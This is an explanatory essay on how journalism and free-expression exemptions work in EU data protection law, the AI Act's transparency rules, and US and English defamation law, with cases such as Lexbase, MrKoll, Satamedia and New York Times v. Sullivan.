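# Journalism and free-expression exemptions and the reach of AI transparency rules

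## What are journalism and expression exemptions, and why do laws contain them?

Many laws that apply to anyone who publishes exempt journalism, art, satire or scholarship from some of their duties. An exemption, or carve-out, is a clause that frees certain speakers, purposes or kinds of content from a duty the law otherwise imposes. Older exemptions appear in data protection, defamation, platform and election law. The newest are in AI transparency rules, which require companies and publishers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or seeing AI-made content.

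In January 2026, the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* and its website began using an "AI rewrite specialist" to turn reporters' notes into articles with a chatbot. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the specialist and the reporter both check each draft, especially the quotations, because the chatbot is most likely to get those wrong. An editor there says that errors occur but none has been published, though this is the newsroom's own count. Most of these stories carry only the reporter's name. When the reporter did little more than forward a press release, the byline also names an "Express Desk", and a note quoted in SEJ's *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn't Human* says that staff reviewed the article.

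At the other end are the sites that NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sources, calls AI content farms. They publish AI-written and often inaccurate news to earn advertising revenue or spread propaganda. NewsGuard has identified more than 3,000 of them, and The Decoder reports that the number doubled within a year and grows by 300 to 500 sites a month. Some were already publishing hundreds of articles a day when NewsGuard had found only 49, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. Such a site might have no named editor and publish articles that nobody has read beforehand.

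The EU treats the two publishers differently, even though both texts came from a language model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) contain nearly this pair of examples. A newspaper article that AI has altered needs no notice if the editor-in-chief has controlled it and the publisher answers for it, while a website posting AI articles on EU policy without deliberate human review must disclose their origin. The Commission says the disclosure rules are meant to reduce deception, misinformation and manipulation at scale. An editor who checks the facts and a publisher whom an injured person can sue already provide some of that protection. The anonymous site has neither, so the notice is the only warning its readers get.

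That makes an exemption tolerable, but the reason lawmakers would want one comes from the law of free expression.

### Why lawmakers exempt expression

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Council of Europe's *Protecting the right to freedom of expression* reproduces, guarantees the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". A state may restrict this freedom if the restriction rests on law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the same freedom within EU law, and EU judges must take account of Convention case law when interpreting it. In the United States, the First Amendment forbids laws abridging the freedom of speech or of the press.

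A duty to register, disclose or delete can conflict with any of these guarantees when it applies to someone who publishes. Without an exemption, judges have to resolve the conflict case by case, and a small publisher may not be able to afford to litigate. An exemption resolves part of the conflict in advance.

In *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026), a case about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that EU lawmakers reserved the regulation's large derogations for journalistic, academic, artistic and literary expression because of their function in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) describes the press's function as that of a "watchdog" that supplies the public with what it has a right to receive.

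The second reason is a worry that officials would end up making editors' decisions. A data protection authority that could enforce every one of its rules against a newspaper would have to decide whether the paper really needed to name a person or keep a photograph for ten years. The European Court of Human Rights treats even a court order to print a retraction as an exception to editorial discretion, and it gives bans imposed before publication its most careful scrutiny because news loses its value within days. Bulgaria's parliament listed ten criteria for weighing a publication against the privacy of the person in it. The country's Constitutional Court struck the list down in November 2019 as state interference with expression, as Verfassungsblog's *The GDPR's Journalistic Exemption and its Side Effects* (2023) recounts. The Hungarian civil liberties group TASZ warned in a court intervention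 that data protection law could become a parallel system of prior restraint, in which powerful people get reporting removed without ever disputing its truth.

Journalism exemptions also help protect sources. The GDPR gives people a right to ask an organisation what data it holds on them and where the data came from. Without an exemption, the subject of an investigation could use this right to ask a reporter who talked. The European Commission warned in 2020 that data protection rules should not put pressure on journalists to disclose their sources. A constitutional guarantee may not be enough to protect them. In *Branzburg v. Hayes*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1972) held that the First Amendment does not excuse a reporter from answering a grand jury's questions about a crime, even if the reporter has promised a source silence. Any further protection has to come from elsewhere, typically a statute,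 and its drafters have to define who counts as a reporter.

### Three tests and a shortcut

Laws use three kinds of test to settle that last question. A **status test** depends on who the speaker is. Italy, for example, gives its data protection exemption to professional journalists, including freelances on an official register. A **purpose test** depends on what the activity is for. Under the EU judges' approach in the *Buivids* case, someone whom national law does not recognise as a journalist can still claim the exemption, provided their sole aim was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. A **process test** depends on how the publisher made the content. The EU's rule on AI-written text, for example, considers whether a competent person examined the substance before publication and whether someone holds legal responsibility for it.

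Under **self-declaration**, a speaker can satisfy any of these tests by stating that it meets the conditions, and the statement stands until someone challenges it. The European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation of 2024, uses a similar system. Outlets declare to the largest online platforms that they are genuine media services, and in return get procedural protections when a platform moderates their posts. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* notes that AI-assisted content qualifies only if a human takes meaningful responsibility for it.

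Real exemptions combine these tests. The GDPR's exemption is on its face a purpose test, covering processing "for journalistic purposes". But in its July 2026 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted those words to require editing, or at least an editorial policy, and verification of the facts, which are matters of process. It also required compliance with the profession's ethical codes, which is close to a status test.

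Any of these tests can be too wide or too narrow. The old EU definition of journalism, disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public in any medium, fits a data broker or a content farm about as well as it fits a newspaper. A professional register excludes those, but it also excludes bloggers, campaign groups and two-person local sites. Status tests can also be too wide, since an impostor may obtain a press card. Process tests seem better in principle because they include a blogger who checks her work and exclude a large publisher that does not. But compliance is hard to prove, because a reviewed article can look exactly like an unreviewed one and the publisher holds the evidence. In practice, process tests therefore tend to rely on publishers' own declarations.

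Whether it is worse to draw an exemption too narrowly or too broadly depends on the duty involved. A blogger who falls outside a data protection exemption may have to hand over notes, while one who falls outside a labelling exemption has to add a line saying that AI wrote the text. A narrow test that would be harsh in data protection law may therefore be bearable in a labelling law.

### Use, abuse and four questions

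Courts often want press exemptions to cover people outside the press, so an outsider who relies on one is not necessarily exploiting a loophole. The European Court of Human Rights regards the watchdog role of non-governmental organisations as "of similar importance to that of the press", has recognised the same role in a retired Maltese politician who wrote regular opinion columns, and gives strong protection to academic researchers. Neither mixed motives nor charging money disqualifies a publisher. In 2022 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal let a journalist with a personal motive keep the exemption because the publication as a whole served to inform the public about someone's fraud.

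A speaker abuses an exemption by benefiting from it when the reason for granting it is absent, even if the speaker breaks no rule. The Swedish company Legal Newsdesk runs Lexbase, a database where paying users can look up people who have been through the criminal courts. A man convicted in 2011 asked the company to erase his data. The judgment stayed online until February 2024, and he sued for 300,000 kronor (about €26,000). The company replied with a certificate from the Swedish Press and Broadcasting Authority that gave the database constitutional protection as free expression.

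Four questions bring out how an exemption like this works, and they serve for any other.

- **Who qualifies?** In Lexbase's case, a database with a certificate.
- **What must they show?** The certificate itself.
- **Who checks?** The authority that issues it. Afterwards, Swedish law bars public bodies from acting against the content unless the constitutional law on expression allows it.
- **Which duties fall away?** On the Swedish court's reading of national law, the whole GDPR, which left the man with nothing but the law of defamation.

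No step in that chain requires anyone to show that Lexbase edits or verifies anything. The Court of Justice of the European Union objected on two of the four points. First, it held that selling access to conviction records is not journalism unless the seller edits them or follows an editorial policy, verifies the facts and keeps to journalists' ethical rules. It saw no sign that Lexbase did so, but left the final finding to the Swedish court. Second, even for real journalism, a member state may not remove a person's right to complain to a data protection authority, to go to court over a breach of the regulation or to claim compensation.

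The fourth question is easy to neglect. Lexbase's certificate kept an entire body of law from applying to it. An exemption from an AI disclosure rule removes only the duty to give one notice, so defamation, data protection and copyright law still apply. An impostor therefore gains much less from it per article, though a site that publishes hundreds of articles a day gains that benefit hundreds of times.

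### The vocabulary of AI transparency rules

The EU's version of these rules, Article 50 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026 and assigns duties to two kinds of actor. The **provider** develops an AI system and places it on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name. The **deployer** uses the system under its own authority. A newspaper that subscribes to a commercial chatbot is a deployer, and the chatbot's maker is the provider. The paper's individual reporters are not deployers, and neither is a social network that merely carries the article. The Act does not cover people acting in a purely personal capacity. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the example of someone who makes deep fakes privately and posts them on social media. That person becomes a deployer once they regularly earn money from it.

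Deployers must label two kinds of content. A **deep fake** is AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles real or plausible people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. **Public-interest text** is AI-generated or AI-altered writing published to inform the public on matters such as politics, health or the environment. A **label** is a notice that people can see or hear without special tools. Providers, in turn, must add **machine-readable marking**, a hidden signal such as a watermark or signed metadata that software can detect. The European Commission says explicitly that a deployer cannot rely on the hidden signal in place of the label, because readers do not perceive it.

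So when an editor's review exempts a newspaper article, it removes only the duty to label it. The chatbot's maker still has to mark the output, so an unlabelled article may still carry a mark showing that AI produced it. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, describes the invisible watermark that the AI company Anthropic now embeds in text from Claude models released after 2 August. The watermark is a weak safeguard. Anthropic warns that its absence does not prove a human wrote the text, and Kovalchuk points out that a screenshot or a change of file format is enough to break the provenance trail.

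## Who has used the journalism exemption in data protection law?

People and organisations outside the press have long relied on journalism exemptions in data protection law. They include two companies that sold Finnish tax records by text message, a Latvian man who filmed a police station, a campaign group investigating mining deals, Google, and at least ten Swedish websites where anyone can look up a stranger. Some of them had a good case. In the EU, such claims now depend on Article 85 of the GDPR, which sets few rules itself and leaves most of them to national parliaments.

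### What Article 85 asks of member states

Article 85(1) requires member states to reconcile, by law, the right to data protection with freedom of expression and information. Under Article 85(2), when someone processes personal data for journalistic purposes, or for academic, artistic or literary expression, the state must grant exemptions from listed chapters of the regulation if they are necessary to reconcile the two rights. "Processing" means almost anything one can do with data, including collecting, storing and publishing it.

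| GDPR chapter | Main contents | Can a state lift it for journalism? |
|---|---|---|
| II | Principles: a legal basis, accuracy, storage limits, extra protection for health data and criminal convictions | Yes, if necessary |
| III | Individuals' rights, such as access, correction and erasure | Yes, if necessary |
| IV | Duties of organisations, such as security and record-keeping | Yes, if necessary |
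| V | Transfers of data outside the EU | Yes, if necessary |
| VI | Independent supervisory authorities and their powers | Yes, if necessary |
| VII | Cooperation between those authorities | Yes, if necessary |
| VIII | Remedies: complaints, court action, compensation, fines | No |
| IX | Special situations, such as employment and archives | Yes, if necessary |

A newspaper that enjoyed every one of these exemptions would hardly notice the GDPR until somebody complained or sued.

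The GDPR does not define journalism, and it lets each national parliament judge what is necessary. Its drafters also left the breadth of the exemption unclear. The 1995 directive that it replaced allowed exemptions only for processing "solely" for journalistic purposes. Article 85 of the GDPR omits that word, but the preamble keeps it while also calling for a broad reading of "journalism". The Court of Justice of the European Union accepts that the scope of the exemptions may vary between member states.

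Who can use the exemption varies widely by country. Austria used to exempt media companies and their staff from most of the GDPR, but not bloggers. Its Constitutional Court struck the clause down in December 2022 because it always put the press's interests first, without weighing them against the interests of the people whose data were used. Romania's 2018 law exempts journalism only if the person the data describe has plainly made them public, or if the data are closely tied to that person's public role or to the public character of the events. Sweden has protected the press by constitutional statute since 1766, and its parliament gave that protection precedence over the GDPR wherever the two conflict.

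The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, but its journalism exemption, in the Data Protection Act 2018, depends on what the publisher believes. A rule does not apply to the extent that the publisher reasonably believes complying would be incompatible with journalism. The publisher must also be working towards publication and reasonably believe that publication would be in the public interest. In judging the public interest, it must take account of professional codes, such as the BBC's editorial guidelines and the Editors' Code that most newspapers follow.

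A belief that publication is in the public interest can be reasonable even if it is mistaken, so a British judge does not remake the editor's decision, but someone must have made that decision. In 2018, two businessmen with old convictions asked the High Court in London to order Google to remove links about them from its search results. Google invoked the journalism exemption in an earlier Act, which had similar rules. The judge, Mark Warby, held that journalism does not include every activity that conveys information, and found no evidence that anyone at Google had considered the public interest in the links before the complaints arrived.

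Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates corruption, had more success with the exemption. It had reported on how a company linked to the mining billionaire Beny Steinmetz obtained iron ore rights in Guinea. Steinmetz and three associates demanded the personal data that the group held on them and sued when it refused. They argued that a campaigning organisation could not claim an exemption meant for journalists. British law requires a court to pause a claim about unpublished journalistic material so that the data protection regulator can consider it first, and in December 2014 the regulator sided with Global Witness. The decision seems right, because the group had researched a matter of public interest and published its findings, and the requests could have exposed its sources.

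### Tax records and a police station

The EU's broad definition of journalism comes from a case about two Finnish companies whose business was unlike a typical newspaper's. Tax records are public in Finland, and Markkinapörssi collected them from tax offices and printed them in a paper, *Veropörssi*, which listed about 1.2 million people by municipality and income bracket. It then passed the data to a sister company, Satamedia, which let anyone text in a name and receive that person's income for about two euros.

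Finland's data protection ombudsman tried to stop this, and the Finnish Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether it was journalism. In its *Satamedia* judgment of December 2008, the Court of Justice held that an activity is journalistic if its object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, whatever the medium. Following the directive, it required this to be the activity's sole object. The exemption could apply to people outside media companies and to those working for profit. The Court of Justice left the Finnish court to apply the test.

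The Finnish court decided in 2009 that publishing the whole database was not journalism, and the authorities banned the companies from processing tax data on that scale. The companies complained to the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, and lost on the main point in June 2017. The judges found, by fifteen votes to two, that there was no breach of the companies' freedom of expression. They accepted that the public has an interest in access to tax data, but not that this created an interest in the mass distribution of raw data without analysis. They also held it against the companies that, after the ombudsman objected, they had dropped a request for electronic records and paid people to copy the records by hand at local tax offices.

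In cases about the same database, the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg defined journalism very broadly, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg set a sensible limit. The rulings are compatible, since a state can accept that an activity is journalistic and still find that a particular exemption is not necessary. But the broad definition excluded so little that the necessity test became essential.

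*Buivids*, decided in February 2019, shows the benefit of defining journalism widely. Sergejs Buivids filmed officers at a Latvian police station while he was making a statement there, and put the video on YouTube. The Latvian data protection authority told him to take it down because he had not informed the officers why he was filming. He said he wanted to draw attention to police conduct he considered unlawful. The Court of Justice held that a private person can be doing journalism, including by uploading a video to YouTube, but that not everything online that contains personal data qualifies. The Latvian court had to decide whether his sole aim was to inform the public, and then weigh the video against the officers' privacy. The factors included the video's contribution to a public debate, how he had obtained it, and whether he could have limited the intrusion.

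### How Swedish data brokers acquired the protection of the press

Swedish law avoids both questions. The country's Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression automatically protects databases run by newspaper offices, professional publishers and news agencies. Anyone else can get the same protection with a publishing certificate (*utgivningsbevis*), which officials grant without examining what the service is for. The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb (2024) set out the conditions in a complaint against MrKoll, one of the largest people-search sites. Transmissions must come from Sweden, the service must be organised in the form the law describes, a qualified responsible editor must have accepted the post, and the service's name must not be easy to confuse with another's.

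The certificate works together with a clause in Sweden's 2018 data protection act, under which the GDPR does not apply where it would conflict with the constitutional laws on the press and expression. MrKoll took this to mean that the GDPR did not apply to its website at all.

MrKoll collects records from public authorities and indexes about 8.4 million people aged 16 or over. noyb says the data include home addresses, telephone numbers, property values, cars, civil proceedings and criminal records. According to a letter from IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, users could also see who was the most searched-for person in their municipality and who had just moved in. In October 2023 the man noyb represents asked MrKoll to remove him. The company refused within hours, saying that permanent removal was possible only for people with a protected identity or a confidentiality mark in the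 population register.

The number of services that have used this route is uncertain, but it is at least ten. *How do I remove my personal data from open online websites*, by the Swedish digital rights group DFRI, lists ten and describes them as only some of the most common. Eight are general people-search or directory sites, such as Ratsit, Merinfo, Hitta and MrKoll. The other two, Lexbase and Krimfup, cover people with criminal convictions. The privacy group noyb found that the Swedish tax authority sells personal data to companies of this kind.

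Sweden's parliament can limit the protection by banning publication of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or political opinions, in a searchable collection that creates a particular risk of improper intrusion. Criminal convictions are not on the list, and the law site nj.se reports that proposals to add them failed in parliament twice.

The certificates also had some limits in practice. IMY explained in *Administrative fine of 35 000 EUR imposed on the Swedish website Mrkoll.se* (2019) that MrKoll had run a credit information business unlawfully, which brought it under the Credit Information Act and the GDPR. But that did not help people who only wanted to be left out of the index. IMY, then called Datainspektionen, reported in *Klagomål mot personsöktjänster med frivilligt utgivningsbevis maj 2018–oktober 2019* (2020) that people-search sites were already one of the most common subjects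 of complaint in the GDPR's first year and a half.

The Swedish government inquiry *Personuppgifter och mediegrundlagarna* (SOU, 2024) reported that criminals use the services to choose and research victims of fraud and theft, often elderly people. Easy access to home addresses also exposes public employees to threats, which can make them hesitate to do their jobs. The inquiry concluded that the services had little to do with the news and political debate that the constitutional laws are meant to protect.

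It also thought the services were a danger to the press. If data brokers keep their protection, public confidence in Sweden's special rules for expression may weaken, and pressure may grow to regulate journalism differently. This is a better argument for closing the loophole than privacy alone, because it gives newspapers a reason to support the change.

The inquiry considered an exception for all processing that is not journalistic, academic, artistic or literary, which would have matched the GDPR closely, but it preferred a narrower one. Its proposal would cover only searchable collections of personal data whose publication creates a particular risk of improper intrusion, judged mainly by the kind of data, the extent of publication and its purpose. Doubtful cases should be decided in favour of free expression. This design is attractive because nobody has to define journalism, and a small,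 unconventional magazine without a searchable index would always fall outside the exception.

noyb's legal argument was more direct. Article 85 allows exemptions only for certain purposes and only where they are necessary, whereas Sweden gave one to anybody with a certificate. Selling a woman's telephone number or the value of a couple's house does not contribute to any public debate, noyb argued, and MrKoll did nothing to soften the intrusion.

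IMY was slow to accept this. In March 2024 an administrative court of appeal ruled that certificates do not always take precedence over the GDPR, and IMY announced a review of how it handled complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sweden*. Two months later IMY (2024) decided that it could at least investigate services with certificates, but left open how far the GDPR's substantive rules applied to them. In November 2024 it refused noyb's request for urgent treatment and opened an investigation, according to noyb's case page *C077 Nusvar AB*, named after MrKoll's owner. By then the Lexbase case was already pending at the EU Court of Justice.

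### What the Court of Justice decided in July 2026

*Efter förhandsavgörandet* (Eriksson, 2026) reports that a man claimed damages in Sweden's Attunda district court, complaining that Lexbase kept publishing a conviction that the state had already deleted from its criminal records register. A certificate before the court seemed to defeat his claim. The court referred three questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and none of the answers helped Lexbase.

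The first question was whether a state can create exemptions for purposes other than the four that Article 85 names. The Court held that it cannot, because the power to exempt comes only from paragraph 2, whose list of purposes is complete. The best argument for allowing other exemptions is the word "including" in paragraph 1, which implies that journalism is only one example of what states must reconcile with data protection. The Court agreed that there are others, but states can reconcile two rights without exempting anyone. Because the list in paragraph 2 is complete, the Court also read it strictly, so a state cannot lift chapters of the GDPR for a general category such as "holders of a publishing certificate".

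The Court held that states may not remove the remedies in Chapter VIII of the GDPR, because that chapter is not on the list of those from which they may derogate. Defamation law was a poor substitute for these remedies, because a publisher escapes criminal liability for defamation if publication was justified and the information was true, and a court judgment is normally an accurate record of what the court decided. States may still set procedural rules for GDPR claims, but they cannot add substantive conditions.

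Paragraph 2 allows a state to exempt journalism from Chapter VI, which gives data protection authorities their powers of investigation, but the state must keep the right in Chapter VIII to complain to the authority. The court did not explain what a complaint can achieve if the authority that receives it has no power to investigate a newspaper.

The third question was whether selling unedited court judgments online can be journalism. The Court kept the broad definition from *Satamedia* but held that it cannot cover every form of expression, and that the way people produce journalism partly distinguishes it. It drew its conditions of editing, verification and professional ethics from Strasbourg case law. The editing has to be regular or professional, though a publisher who leaves material unchanged can still meet this condition by selecting it in accordance with editorial decisions. Even the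 facts behind an opinion need checking. For the ethics condition, the Court cited the 2017 Strasbourg judgment against Satamedia, among other authorities.

The Court also made clear that a publication can qualify as journalism even if it is online, charges money, or deals with criminal convictions. The sensitivity of the data matters only afterwards, when deciding whether free expression justifies lifting a particular rule. The exemption can also cover material that a reporter gathers before publication, including material the reporter decides not to use. This protection is valuable because a reporter's notes on people who never appear in an article may be more revealing than the article.

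Under the Court's separate test for raw documents, supplying court records counts as journalism only if they are intended exclusively for journalistic work, even though reporters may well find them useful. Lexbase sold them to anyone who paid. On this reasoning, a database open only to newsrooms might qualify, but it would not if the public could also log in.

The editing and verification conditions are easy to defend, and they are close to the human review that the AI Act requires before an AI-written text can be published without a label. The ethics condition is harder to defend. The Court's general test requires "compliance" with professional codes, which a conscientious amateur could achieve. But in assessing Lexbase, the Court asked whether the company "is subject to" those codes, which sounds more like belonging to a press council. If national courts adopt the stricter reading, they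 will exclude many of the bloggers and campaigners whom the earlier cases included.

*Buivids* is a good test of this because it involved one man with one video and no editorial policy beyond deciding to upload it. Choosing what to film and publish might count as an editorial decision, and a video of an event is in a sense its own verification. It is unclear whether he followed a code that he may never have read. The Court did not cite *Buivids* in its reasoning, so it has neither confirmed nor overruled it.

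### Enforcement in Sweden since the judgment

Within three months, a Swedish appeal court applied the new test to a case involving AI. Vivalto, a news agency with a publishing certificate, had asked prosecutors for documents that included penal orders, which settle minor crimes without a trial. The court refused access. Kindbom (2026) reports in *Nyhetsbyrå nekas få ut handlingar* that the court held that databases of criminal cases with AI-generated articles are not journalism. The reasoning matters well beyond Sweden because language models make it very easy to generate an article for every record in a database, and readers who see only the finished page might mistake it for a newsroom's work.

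On 3 November 2026, IMY decided noyb's case and three others, reprimanding the companies behind Lexbase, Krimfup, MrKoll and Upplysning. It had received some 3,800 complaints about them, according to Karpmyr (2026) in *IMY*. IMY found that the services had no journalistic purpose and that Sweden's exemption went further than is allowed by EU law, which prevails where the two conflict.

Lexbase and Krimfup must now ensure that users cannot find data about crimes by searching for a name, personal identity number or address, according to *IMY* (2026) in the union magazine Kollega. MrKoll and Upplysning were at fault for not honouring erasure requests. IMY's director general, Eric Leijonram, said that lawmakers never meant the certificates to produce search services on this scale.

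The sanctions were mild. IMY imposed no fines and its announcement gave no deadline, according to TrustList's *Sweden's IMY says people-search sites must honour the GDPR*, a news item on a site that lists and ranks software. By then the companies had relied on their certificates for more than eight years under the GDPR, and the certificates are still valid. An assessment of how much a loophole matters should include those years as well as the eventual ruling. The man who sued Lexbase returned to the Attunda court in October, with the Luxembourg judgment now in his favour.

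### When the subject of a story uses data protection law

Journalists complain of the opposite, that people with something to hide use data protection law to stop reporting. In November 2018 Romania's data protection authority wrote to RISE Project, an investigative outlet that had linked the leader of the governing party to a company under investigation for fraud. The authority asked where the reporters had obtained the personal data they had posted on Facebook and mentioned fines of up to €20 million. In January 2020 the Hungarian edition of *Forbes* had to withdraw an issue that listed the country's richest people, after the family behind an energy drink company obtained a court order on data protection grounds.

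A report on abusive lawsuits across Europe suggests that these cases are not isolated. The blog post *When the GDPR is weaponized to shut journalists up* quotes press coverage of the report, which found that companies, entrepreneurs and politicians increasingly use data protection rules to make journalists back away from critical stories. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't show how large the trend is. The individual cases are better evidence, and the Romanian one shows that the pressure can come from the regulator.

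TASZ, the Hungarian civil liberties group, argues that the exemption does not put journalists outside the law, because people can still rely on press law, civil liability, criminal law in narrow cases and the ordinary standards of journalistic care. This argument is convincing for a magazine with a named editor and a story that may be wrong, but much weaker for a people-search site, where the record is usually accurate and the harm comes from making it searchable.

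noyb and the journalists disagree less than one might expect. In its complaint against MrKoll, noyb gives the example of a politician who uses the right to erasure to have his name removed from an article about corruption. It calls such a request abusive, and explains that Article 85 requires exemptions for exactly this reason. Both sides would give RISE Project an exemption and refuse one to MrKoll.

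Organisations with ties to both journalism and background-check databases are harder to classify. Siren is a Swedish news agency that finds material in court files and supplies it to newspapers and broadcasters. In July 2026, a few days before the Luxembourg judgment, Sweden's prosecutors refused to give it files because of its connection with Acta Publica, a database used for background checks. Gräsberg (2026) reports in *Nytt bakslag för Siren* that the Economic Crime Authority had already taken the same position.

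The Swedish Supreme Court's *Decision Ä 3457-24* describes how an appeal court had earlier ordered the release of a large number of criminal case documents to Siren, with a reservation restricting what the agency could do with the personal data in them. That seems better than refusal because it allows the reporting and blocks the resale. A flat refusal also deprives the newspapers that depend on Siren of the court files, although nobody has accused them of selling personal data.

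## Who benefits from the speech protections in defamation law?

Under Swedish law, the people listed on Lexbase could only sue for defamation, and defamation law also has strong protections for speakers. It lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation, but several rules keep such suits from silencing criticism. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the main rules protect anyone who publishes, not only the press. They depend mostly on what the speaker knew or how carefully the speaker checked, and a judge looks into that only after somebody sues.

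### What American and English judges expect of a speaker

In March 1960 a civil rights committee bought a full page in the *New York Times* to raise money for Martin Luther King's legal defence. The advertisement described police action against protesters in Montgomery, Alabama, and got several details wrong. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued the newspaper and four Black ministers whose names appeared in the text, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1964) overturned the award. It held that a public official must prove **actual malice**, meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

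The Court also held that a statement keeps its constitutional protection even in a paid advertisement, so from the beginning the rule covered people who were not journalists. Later decisions extended it to statements about public figures, such as celebrities and prominent activists. Private people who sue need to prove less. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), they can recover for actual harm if the speaker was at least negligent.

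Bloggers had to go to court for the same treatment. Crystal Cox wrote posts accusing a bankruptcy trustee, Kevin Padrick, and his firm, Obsidian Finance Group, of fraud, corruption and money-laundering. The Digital Media Law Project's *A Quick Thought on Bloggers, Opinion, and Today's Ruling* (2014) recounts that the trial judge applied a test based on the speaker's status and refused her the protection of *Gertz*. A jury then awarded the plaintiffs $2.5 million. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, ordered a new trial in January 2014. According to the summary in Justia's *Obsidian Finance Group v. Cox* (2014), it held that First Amendment protection does not depend on training, ties to a news organisation or trying to get both sides of a story.

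Because Padrick was a private figure, *Obsidian* gave Cox the protection of the negligence rule, with actual malice required only for damages awarded without proof of harm. This holding is a little narrower than the extension of actual malice to bloggers that is sometimes attributed to the case, but the court's reasoning covers both rules. In the passage that Cox's appeal lawyer quotes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bloggers = Media for First Amendment Libel Law Purposes* (2014), the court calls a distinction between the institutional press and other speakers "unworkable".

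Actual malice depends on the speaker's state of mind, which can favor publishers who don't read their automated articles. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that failing to investigate does not prove actual malice. The plaintiff needs evidence that the defendant seriously doubted the truth of the statement. Someone who runs a content farm and never reads the articles has no doubts about them, while an editor who hesitated over a sentence in a draft has created evidence against herself. A plaintiff could argue that publishing unread chatbot text is itself reckless because everybody knows that chatbots invent things, but a similar argument has already failed against a chatbot's maker.

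English judges, by contrast, made checking part of the defence. Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, sued the *Sunday Times* over an article suggesting that he had misled his parliament. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, recognised a defence for responsible publication on matters of public interest. Lord Nicholls listed ten factors, including the source, the urgency, the steps taken to verify the story and whether the paper had asked its subject for comment. The *Sunday Times* still lost because it had left out the explanation that Reynolds gave to parliament.

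Lawyers called this the "responsible journalism" defence, but judges did not confine it to journalists. In a 2008 Jamaican appeal, the Privy Council accepted that a politician speaking at a public meeting could use it, but rejected his defence because he had not done enough to check what he said.

Section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 replaced the *Reynolds* defence in England and Wales. The publisher must show that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that the publisher reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. The court considers all the circumstances and makes allowance for editorial judgement. The Act omits Lord Nicholls's list, and in 2020 the Supreme Court warned judges against using it as a checklist. But a failure to ask the subject for comment is still relevant.

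Section 4 has also helped people outside the press. In 2016 Mark Warby, the judge who later refused Google the journalism exemption, upheld the defence of a bereaved father who had criticised prosecutors in statements and interviews. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2018 and did not require the father to make all the checks that a professional reporter would.

Section 4 gives an operator who publishes unread AI text a weak defence, because it is hard to show a reasonable belief about an article that nobody read. But it also requires honest publishers to prove that they took care, often in an expensive trial. When a politician sues an American newspaper, the burden is mostly on the politician to prove what the editors were thinking.

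### Winning by not being taken seriously

Defamation also requires a statement of fact, and American judges dismiss suits over opinion and obvious exaggeration. In December 2018 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson told viewers that two women had threatened to ruin Donald Trump's career unless he gave them money, which he said sounded like a classic case of extortion. One of the women, Karen McDougal, sued. Fox's lawyers argued that viewers would understand from the programme's general tenor that he was not stating actual facts. In September 2020 a federal judge in New York agreed, reasoning that anyone who knew Carlson's reputation would listen with scepticism. The judge also found that McDougal had not adequately alleged actual malice.

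Rachel Maddow of MSNBC won in a similar way. In July 2019 she reported that a journalist at One America News, a rival channel, was also working for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and added that the channel "really literally is paid Russian propaganda". The channel's owner, Herring Networks, sued for more than $10 million. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that reasonable viewers would have understood the remark as an exaggeration of the story she had just told accurately.

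The Maddow ruling is easier to defend, because her viewers had the facts in front of them and could judge the exaggeration. The Carlson ruling relied on the speaker's reputation, so a host gains protection by becoming known as someone not to be believed. The judge's view of what a reasonable viewer would think does not help viewers who do believe him.

Fox also argued that its broadcasts about the voting-machine company Dominion were opinion, but a Delaware judge rejected the argument in 2023. Fox then settled for $787.5 million.

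### California's anti-SLAPP law and its repair

Herring lost under a California statute meant for much weaker defendants than MSNBC. In the 1980s two University of Denver professors, George Pring and Penelope Canan, studied lawsuits against people for activities such as signing petitions, writing to officials or speaking at public meetings. They called these suits strategic lawsuits against public participation, or SLAPPs. The plaintiff does not need to win, because the cost of a defence is enough to quieten most people.

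California's anti-SLAPP statute of 1992 lets the defendant ask for early dismissal, usually within 60 days of receiving the complaint. The request generally halts discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. The defendant must show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning connected with a public issue. The plaintiff must then produce enough evidence to show a probability of winning. A plaintiff who cannot do so loses the claim and pays the defendant's legal fees, which came to about $250,000 in Herring's case. A defendant whose request fails can appeal immediately, and the case is normally paused during the appeal.

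The statute did not limit these advantages to individuals, and in 1997 the legislature told judges to interpret it broadly. Companies began to use it against customers. Consumers sued DuPont Merck, which made the blood thinner Coumadin, alleging that it had misled the public and regulators to hold off a cheaper generic. In 2000 a California appeal court held that the company's statements concerned a public issue because so many people took the drug. The consumers therefore had to show that they would probably win when the company held most of the evidence.

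Judges did not always accept this. In 2003 an appeal court refused protection to the seller of a pill marketed for breast enlargement, reasoning that claims about what one product does do not contribute to a public issue. But even a failed motion helped a company by delaying the case.

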